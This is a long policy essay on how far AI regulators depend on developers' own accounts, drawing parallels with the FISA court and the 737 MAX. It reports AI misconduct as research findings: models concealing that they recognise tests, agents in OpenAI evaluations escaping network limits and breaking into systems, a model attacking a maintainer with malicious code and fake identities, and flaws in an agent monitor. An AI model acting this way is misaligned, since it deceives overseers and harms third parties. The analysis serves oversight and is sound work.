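Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. This is the most direct approach to understanding opaque learned systems, and by 2026 it had produced useful findings about particular behaviors.

One way to study a model is to look for patterns of internal activity that go with a recognizable idea. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a pattern that appeared when the model processed text about scams and fraud. The same pattern appeared when someone asked the model to play a human character, even for a harmless purpose such as customer service training. The model may have treated the role as a deception, or it may have been checking for deception so that it could refuse if necessary. The researchers could not determine which.

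Interfering with a pattern and watching what changes gives researchers better evidence than a correlation, because they cause the change themselves. When researchers suppressed a pattern related to testing in Opus 4.6, the model mentioned tests less and became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. In three other tests, including one for blackmail, its rate of bad behavior stayed near zero.

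Such experiments are hard to interpret. Suppressing random patterns in Opus 4.5 had similar but weaker effects, so some of the change came simply from disturbing the model. In the blackmail scenario, suppression nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's written remarks about testing, but a second tool, which translates internal activity into words, still found signs of unwritten awareness fairly often. Anthropic also raised the possibility that asking "is this a test?" is just part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, suppressing the pattern would disable a useful defense and reveal little about how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

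Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs, in about 29 percent of behavioral test transcripts, that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Good conduct in a test has therefore become weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

No one has used these methods to produce a full account of a frontier model's goals or reasoning. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgment by studying a model in isolation. It added that neuroscientists likewise cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. The company therefore combined evidence from the model's internals with behavioral tests, records of training and experience with earlier models.

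Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it likely but not certain that they would have caught a harmful goal that was active across many kinds of situations. It did not think they were likely to catch bad behavior that appeared only in situations they had not studied. Its April report supported this caution with the example of an audit that had missed a fault researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The fault appeared only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file.

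## How far AI regulators depend on developers' own accounts

The surveillance court misunderstood the phone records program from August 2006 until January 2009 because the NSA wrote the description of its own program, the judges could not test that description, and the court's staff were lawyers with little chance of spotting a technical mistake. An AI regulator might share some or all of these weaknesses, depending on who writes the description of a model, what officials can demand or test for themselves, and whether they employ people who can judge the information they get.

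### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model it releases. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the company must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

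The company writes every one of these documents. SB 53 gives the emergency office, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, no power to test a model or inspect a training pipeline. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they justify the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

An alert official could still catch some errors by comparing documents. Anyone who read both the system card and the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 could have asked why only the system card mentioned that reasoning text had leaked into the reward signal. But comparing documents would not have revealed the much larger leak that Anthropic disclosed in April, because no published document mentioned it until then.

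New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works in much the same way and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. A dedicated office could build knowledge that California's arrangement does not require, though much will depend on whom it hires.

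In both states, the reporting deadline runs only from when the company learns of the incident. The surveillance court's Rule 13 had the same limit. It required the government to report errors, but the government could report only those it had discovered.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can go much further. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel answers that it previously could only request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that officials can first demand documents, including summaries of training data and reports on models. If the documents are insufficient, they can evaluate the model themselves. They can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model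 from the market.

Developers still write the documents, but officials do not have to rely on them alone. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that access can include the model's weights (its parameters), the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would stop the company from learning which tests they prefer.

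Judge Walton could summon witnesses and demand reports, but he had no engineer to inspect the NSA's database. The Commission can send an engineer to inspect a developer's systems, and it can reopen a closed case if it later finds that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has received are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The weakness is that officials must first decide to use this power, and a description that is wrong but looks complete gives them no obvious reason to do so. Nothing in the NSA's report of August 2006 suggested that its description of the alert list was wrong.

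The Commission has also said it will place more trust in companies that sign its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and will send more information requests to those that do not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. Focusing on non-signatories is a sensible way to ration officials' time, but it means the Commission will tend to ask fewer questions of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have found that their training did not work as they had described it.

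Officials are short of time. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that qualified outside evaluators were even scarcer. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Testing by agreement

The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the federal government, usually by agreement with the developer.

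"Voluntary" may be the wrong word for the administration's AI framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore stop a model without any published right to see how the company trained it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials ask for or who judges the answers.

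Thirty days is also a short time. The surveillance court normally had 30 days to rule on a package of Section 702 rules, but in 2011 Judge Bates needed more than five months after he learned that the description was wrong.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of them as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the first auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

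The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand anything from a developer. It negotiates access instead, and has often obtained it before a model's release, as it did with Opus 4.5.

### Reaching the pipeline and unreleased models

Officials who test a model shortly before release learn little about the pipeline that produced it or how the company's staff have already been using it. The arrangements differ most on these two points.

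| Arrangement | Training pipeline | Models in use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on request; source code and employee-level access during an evaluation | Doubtful before release |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the company reports | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only what the company reports | Only what the company reports |
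| US framework and CAISI | No published requirement | No published requirement |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditors' terms | Depends on the auditors' terms |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement |

The European entry is doubtful because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Much of what developers do with their newest models fits that description, possibly including Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview. Once a model is on the European market, officials could investigate how the company built it, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months.

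California has no power to inspect how developers use their models internally, although its law clearly covers that use. The European Commission can inspect, but it may lack authority over the models that matter most.

### The August risk report

The closest AI parallel to the court learning that it had misunderstood the NSA's systems involves METR, the research group that had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report earlier in the year. METR has no legal powers and depends on companies to give it access.

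Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research, because a company whose models help to build better models could move faster than outside reviewers can follow. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the change.

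In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The surveillance court had also relied on what insiders believed about their own system.

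In August, Anthropic published another risk report. In it, the company said its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, could have demanded an outside review of the report but had not.

METR also received a private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than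 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public statement could be literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, or that the company thought it might already be over the threshold. The cause differed from that of the alert list error, because the people who wrote the report knew the figure and gave it to METR. The statement looks more like generous wording that happened to favor the company, although Anthropic did have a reason to think its estimate was too high.

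### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews and, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

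Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. So the index alone would not establish a doubling.

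METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who can set up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

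METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

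How much companies keep secret seems to depend on the subject. How a company improves its models so quickly is a more valuable secret than how its agents might misbehave. Earlier in 2026, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

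### With and without inside access

People who had seen only public models could reasonably doubt that progress had sped up. As Mowshowitz points out, they could explain the data as a single jump with the Mythos models and an otherwise steady pace. Data from the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Skilled outsiders had also guessed low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

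Outsiders did have some information, however. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that the speed-up was at least 1.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised. A regulator who read the company's documents closely would have understood the situation roughly correctly, but would have had to take the company's word for it.

METR's access was also limited, since Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The NSA could not have withdrawn the alert list from Judge Walton's review, and a developer under investigation by the European Commission would find it hard to withdraw a subject from the investigation.

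Anthropic says it wants to "close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. That would be a large improvement, but evaluators would still share the company's uncertainty. For example, its staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In August 2006, the NSA could have shared everything its lawyers believed about the alert list, and Judge Howard would have been just as wrong because the lawyers were mistaken too.

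Readers of the published assessment, including regulators, now depend on METR much as METR would otherwise have depended on Anthropic. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and has little reason to slant its account in the company's favor. Still, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

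Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Whether METR's findings prompted the change is not public.

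### Officials who test models themselves

AI officials include specialists who can do more than read what developers send them. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its teams design their own experiments. CAISI has found faults that the developer had missed. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the center had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

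The British institute's work after an incident in July 2026 illustrates what documents leave out. During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real, unrelated person. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An official who had relied on the model's answers, or on a description of its values, would have expected it to behave better.

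Private testers have had similar success inside companies. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that ran until 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this, so the testers were relying on the company's account of the repairs.

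A regulator would not need an enormous staff to have this kind of expertise. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it once at each of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors would take about 165 person-weeks, or between three and four years of one person's work. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could do that much work, if it could find the specialists and compel the companies to cooperate.

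The institutes with the most experience of testing have little power to compel anyone, while the AI Office has that power but too few staff. Outside experts could fill some of the gap, but those best able to check a developer's account will often have recently worked with a developer. METR, for example, already works with the British institute and gives technical assistance to the AI Office, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the European Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months.

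## Does the surveillance court's experience carry over to AI? The argument premise by premise

Several writers have warned that AI will make secret government programs harder to oversee. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that Congress and the courts already struggle to check classified decisions. AI adds a second black box, because even the officials who use it cannot see how it reaches its answers. In a review of her book, Lawfare noted that others had linked secrecy and AI opacity before. EPIC cited the surveillance court's reprimands in arguing that overseers must know which methods the intelligence agencies use to build their AI.

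These writers wrote about the government's own AI. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding argument about officials who review private developers, so this section builds it from the court's record and the evidence about developers.

1. The surveillance court approved large NSA programs on the strength of wrong descriptions.
2. A main cause was that people did not understand the systems they were describing.
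3. AI regulators also rely on descriptions that developers write.
4. Developers also have gaps in their knowledge of their own systems.
5. Nothing now in place reliably catches the errors that result.
6. Therefore, AI regulators should expect to approve things they misunderstand.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 would support the conclusion even if the surveillance court had never existed. The court's history matters because it shows that a wrong description can go unnoticed for years, even when careful people report regularly to a judge, as they did at the NSA.

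### How much the court's record can support

The first premise is secure, since the court itself found that the descriptions were wrong. It is harder to say how typical the cases are, because two programs are a small sample and not a random one. The public learned about them through leaks, lawsuits and declassified files, which tend to concern things that went wrong. If a judge approved another program based on an accurate description, the records are probably still secret.

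A former chief judge of the court also described a more effective institution than these cases suggest, saying its judges frequently push back and make agencies modify their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*).

The two NSA programs are weak evidence about ordinary requests to watch one person. They are better evidence about large technical programs, because Judge Bates had counted three misdescribed ones by 2011. That count is not enough to calculate an error rate, but it shows that the problem went beyond a single unlucky report. The judges' habit of pushing back also offers less protection than it seems to, because a judge can object to a doubtful claim in an application, but the false account of the alert list did not look doubtful.

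The second premise is too strong. Lack of understanding explains most of what went wrong with the alert list but only part of the 2011 case, and the causes of the internet metadata violations remain unclear.

In his March 2009 order for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, Judge Walton also pointed to a cause that the premise leaves out. He wrote that the record strongly suggested that the NSA's tools and practices "were never adequately designed to comply" with the rules. The agency had developed its alert process before the court first authorized the program, then adapted it. AI regulators are in a similar position when they write requirements for training pipelines that already exist. An engineer may understand such a pipeline well and still not know that part of it conflicts with a new rule.

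So a more defensible second premise is that lack of understanding was a main cause in one case and a partial cause in another. The argument can still hold with this weaker premise, because it requires only one clear example of the mechanism.

### What outsiders can learn by querying a model

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, states a strong form of the third premise. It argues that we rely "almost entirely" on what developers choose to tell us, with a few independent labs "chipping away" at the problem.

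This underrates how much outsiders can find out for themselves. Anyone with an account can question a released model, repeat the question a thousand times and publish the answers, whereas nobody outside the government could search the NSA's phone records. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic later admitted that its staff had been slow to notice.

The surveillance court has no comparable source of information. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that in too many cases the court still hears only from the government. She added that recent legislation had limited the issues the court's outside advisers may address and had tilted their selection toward former government personnel.

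Public testing is therefore the biggest advantage AI regulators have over the surveillance court. It seriously weakens the third premise for a released model's common behavior, but it helps much less with rare behavior. Suppose testers try a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day if people used the model a million times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may not hold because recent models often recognize tests.

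Outsiders also cannot query a training run or an unreleased model. No user could have discovered by chatting with Claude that reward code had been reading its reasoning text during training. Outsiders who do find something may not know whether it matters to officials. Tech Policy Press has urged the US government to publish the thresholds that trigger its reviews of frontier models, which the government could do while keeping the tests classified.

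### Gaps that developers discovered in 2026

The fourth premise has the most evidence. Besides the errors in reward code, several developers found in the summer of 2026 that they had misjudged what their own test systems would contain.

The most serious case involved OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarizes a UN scientific panel's account of it, published in September. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

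OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The NSA employees who handled the alerts had likewise seen part of the evidence without understanding its significance.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three of the four break-ins it eventually reported. The company already had the transcripts, but apparently it took another developer's disclosure to prompt the search. By late August, according to LawAI (2026), Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. The institute's failure is especially awkward for regulators because the institute is itself a reviewer and was running the test.

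### Would engineers have been enough? The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2009 the surveillance court had lawyers to advise it but no engineers. Other overseers of surveillance have also been short of technical staff. At the end of 2023, only one of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 25 employees was identified as a technologist, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. A natural conclusion is that the court's troubles came from a lack of engineers and that an AI regulator could avoid similar ones by hiring some.

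The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a test of this idea. It employs engineers, and an airliner cannot enter service in the United States without its approval. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered MCAS while the pilots tried to counter it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

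The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) likewise concluded that the FAA lacked a "holistic understanding" of the software. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the House report's findings on what the FAA knew match the technical panel's.

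The FAA's engineers missed the problem partly because of the paperwork. The MAX was an update of an older 737, so Boeing submitted many of its documents as revisions of earlier ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a technical reader could not have learned from these documents how the system was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds without updating the certification plans. The FAA also received important safety analysis too late to influence the design.

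The FAA also had too few engineers. The office that supervised Boeing had 24 for all of the company's airliner programs. Boeing's certification organization, whose employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, had about 1,500 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated the first to Boeing in December. In January it rejected a revision of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

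Boeing also influenced what the engineers examined. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. Boeing replied that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. Both accounts can be true. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that it did not review the software in detail, because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would act only in limited conditions. None of the FAA's 88 papers on particular issues with the aircraft was specifically about MCAS.

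Some of Boeing's leaders did not understand the system either. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but House investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The chief project engineer said he learned of the test result only while preparing for his 2020 interview with the investigators.

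It can be hard to tell ignorance from concealment. One morning in March 2016, two senior managers approved the redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the investigators could not determine whether the pilot knew.

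Technical staff were clearly not sufficient, then, but they can still make a difference. The technical panel believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It thought that if the agency's engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a paper on this unusual use of the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls. The panel made this judgment with hindsight, but its members were well qualified to make it. The FAA had staff who could have understood MCAS, but they relied partly on Boeing to tell them which parts of the aircraft deserved their attention. An AI regulator would have the same weakness if it waited for a suspicious document before examining a model.

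### Do later disclosures mean that oversight works?

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because undetected errors do not appear in anyone's records. The errors that have come to light can be interpreted in two ways.

On the favorable reading, these cases show oversight working. The government itself told the court about the alert list and the upstream problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly reported the errors in their reward code. An organization that meant to deceive its reviewers would be unlikely to disclose such problems.

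This is good evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence that the checks are reliable. The false account of the alert list lasted almost two and a half years, and the internet metadata violations lasted about five years. The discoveries also depended a good deal on luck. If the Justice Department's lawyers had visited the NSA a month later, or asked about something else, the false description would have gone into another report.

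AI developers have corrected themselves faster than the NSA did, often within months. But in a few months a company can train its next model on transcripts from the faulty one. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared AI oversight with fifty older checks, from football referees to vehicle recalls, and noted that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. An error found after three months can therefore do more lasting damage than one the NSA took three years to find, because the agency could at least delete its records.

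The fifth premise holds if "reliably" means before the approval or soon after it, but the premise would be false if it meant that nobody ever finds the errors. It may also become less true with time. The Cato Institute points to the securities industry, where Congress in 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves while a federal agency kept powers in reserve. Congress expanded the agency's authority in 1975, forty-one years later, after experience had exposed gaps. If AI regulation follows that precedent, regulators will learn from their mistakes, but slowly.

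### Understanding a program and refusing it

Another objection is that the court's misunderstanding of the programs may not have mattered much. Judges Walton and Bates both let the collection continue after they learned the facts. The American Prospect describes a similar outcome in March 2026, when a judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools but renewed the program anyway. If judges will not refuse a program they understand, explaining it to them better may achieve little.

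The objection is right that understanding the systems did not end either program. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, after a leak made it public. But a reviewer can be useful without refusing a program. Both judges imposed new conditions on how the NSA handled the data, which they could not have written while they misunderstood how its systems worked.

The FAA's experience was the reverse of the court's. The agency could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until Boeing changed MCAS, and it had good reason to, but it did not know there was a problem. A reviewer needs both the knowledge to recognize a problem and the willingness to act on it.

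Many AI reviewers lack even the power to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They want companies to name people who can, and say that if nobody has used or tested that power, it is "a claim, not a fact". Three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their point still limits the argument, because even a regulator that understood a model perfectly might be unable or unwilling to prevent its release.

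### Is the AI case worse than the original?

In one respect, AI regulators face a harder task than the surveillance court did. The NSA could finish its end-to-end review, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a trained model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, while the NSA's database worked the same way during an audit as at any other time. Rosenbacke and colleagues list this as one way older checks fail, since the system being examined can read the check and plan around it.

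This kind of opacity affects only some of what a regulator needs to know. The errors in reward code, for example, were ordinary engineering faults. A regulator asking how a company trained a model is in much the same position as the court. Its position is worse when it asks what the model will do in a situation nobody has tested, and better when the public can answer the question by using the model.

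The conclusion should also not suggest that most approvals will be mistaken, or that most mistakes will be dangerous. The FAA has relied on manufacturers for decades, and its engineers have no doubt misunderstood systems besides MCAS. Yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in keeping fatal airliner crashes to one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Aviation built that record slowly, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers kept the same basic designs for many years. The 737 MAX, for example, descended from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. AI regulators have no comparable history of failures to learn from, and frontier models change several times a year.

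Some regulators don't approve models before release. In California, for example, no official has to, so a wrong description there would be more likely to make an official fail to ask a question than approve a model by mistake.

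## Remedies that make a developer understand and describe its own system

A duty to answer honestly is not enough, because a developer cannot tell a regulator what it does not know. Its staff also have to find out what they have built before they describe it. The NSA took on several duties of this kind after 2009, and its later record gives some idea of how well they work.

### Checking every component against every commitment

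The NSA's end-to-end review dealt with the problem that each team knew only its own part of the system. An AI developer could do the same by listing the components of its training pipeline and the commitments it has made, then checking each component against each commitment. Suppose a company has promised not to train its models on customers' conversations without their consent. Part of the resulting table might look like this:

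| Component | What staff believed | What they found | Commitment kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text collection | Contains no conversations | A search for known conversations found none | Probably |
| Practice environments | Staff wrote every task | A contractor copied 40 tasks from customers' support chats | No |
| Abuse filter | Not part of training | Learned from customers' chats, and selects the main model's training data | Depends on what "train" means |
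| Transcripts from an older model | Contain no customer data | Nobody kept full records of the older model's training | Unknown |

Before the check, the company would have reported in good faith that it had kept its promise. It now knows that it must repair one breach, settle one question with the regulator and admit one gap.

The main drawback is how long such a review takes. The NSA's director ordered the review in January 2009, and the team finished in late June. Checking all 248 sub-components against all 93 requirements would have meant 23,064 checks, so the team used a short questionnaire to find the systems that needed closer study. A company that releases several models a year cannot pause for five months before each release. It would have to do the full survey once, then have software repeat most of the checks whenever someone changes a component.

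The NSA's inspector general drew up a similar table for the Section 702 program in March 2013, in one of three reports that NSA (2016) released. The table listed each rule, the control meant to enforce it, and a grade for that control. One rule required analysts to destroy certain messages about Americans. The table recorded that nobody routinely checked whether analysts recognized and destroyed them, because checking would cost too much. Without entries like this, a regulator might assume that someone checks every rule.

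Even a thorough map can be incomplete. Within weeks of finishing its review, the NSA found that its search software could show analysts how many contacts a third-hop number had. That information belonged to a fourth hop, which the court did not allow. The feature had existed since about the end of 2001, and the agency noticed it only while testing new software. A map also covers only written commitments, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's exposure of Opus 4's reasoning text, which broke no clear rule.

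### The NSA's compliance office

In 2009 the NSA also created the post of full-time director of compliance, who reported to the agency's head and deputy head, as the Department of Justice told the court. By June 2016 more than 300 people supported the compliance program, according to NSA's *Essential Elements of a Compliance Program* (2016). One team kept the rules in a single collection. Other teams assessed the risk of violations at least once a year and searched the riskiest areas for unreported weaknesses.

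FedScoop reported that the agency had an estimated 35,000 employees, so less than 1 percent of them worked on the program. At the same ratio, an AI company with 5,000 employees would need about 43 people.

All NSA personnel must also report conduct that they reasonably believe may break the rules, according to an NSA fact sheet (2022). This duty works only if employees know the rules and promises, and most of the staff who handled the alert list probably did not. An AI developer could avoid this problem by giving its engineers a searchable list of everything the company has told regulators about the parts they work on.

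Little public evidence shows how much the office achieved. The NSA's own account describes what the staff do but doesn't show that errors became rarer, and analysts were still breaking the rules on upstream searches in 2016. The program has at least lasted. A policy from NSA (2021) applies the program's requirements to everyone who carries out the agency's missions.

Counts of reported errors are also inconclusive. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) counted about a dozen notices to the court between early 2016 and mid-2019 about problems in the later phone records program. The program may have been unusually faulty, or the staff may have become better at finding faults.

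### Agreeing on what words mean

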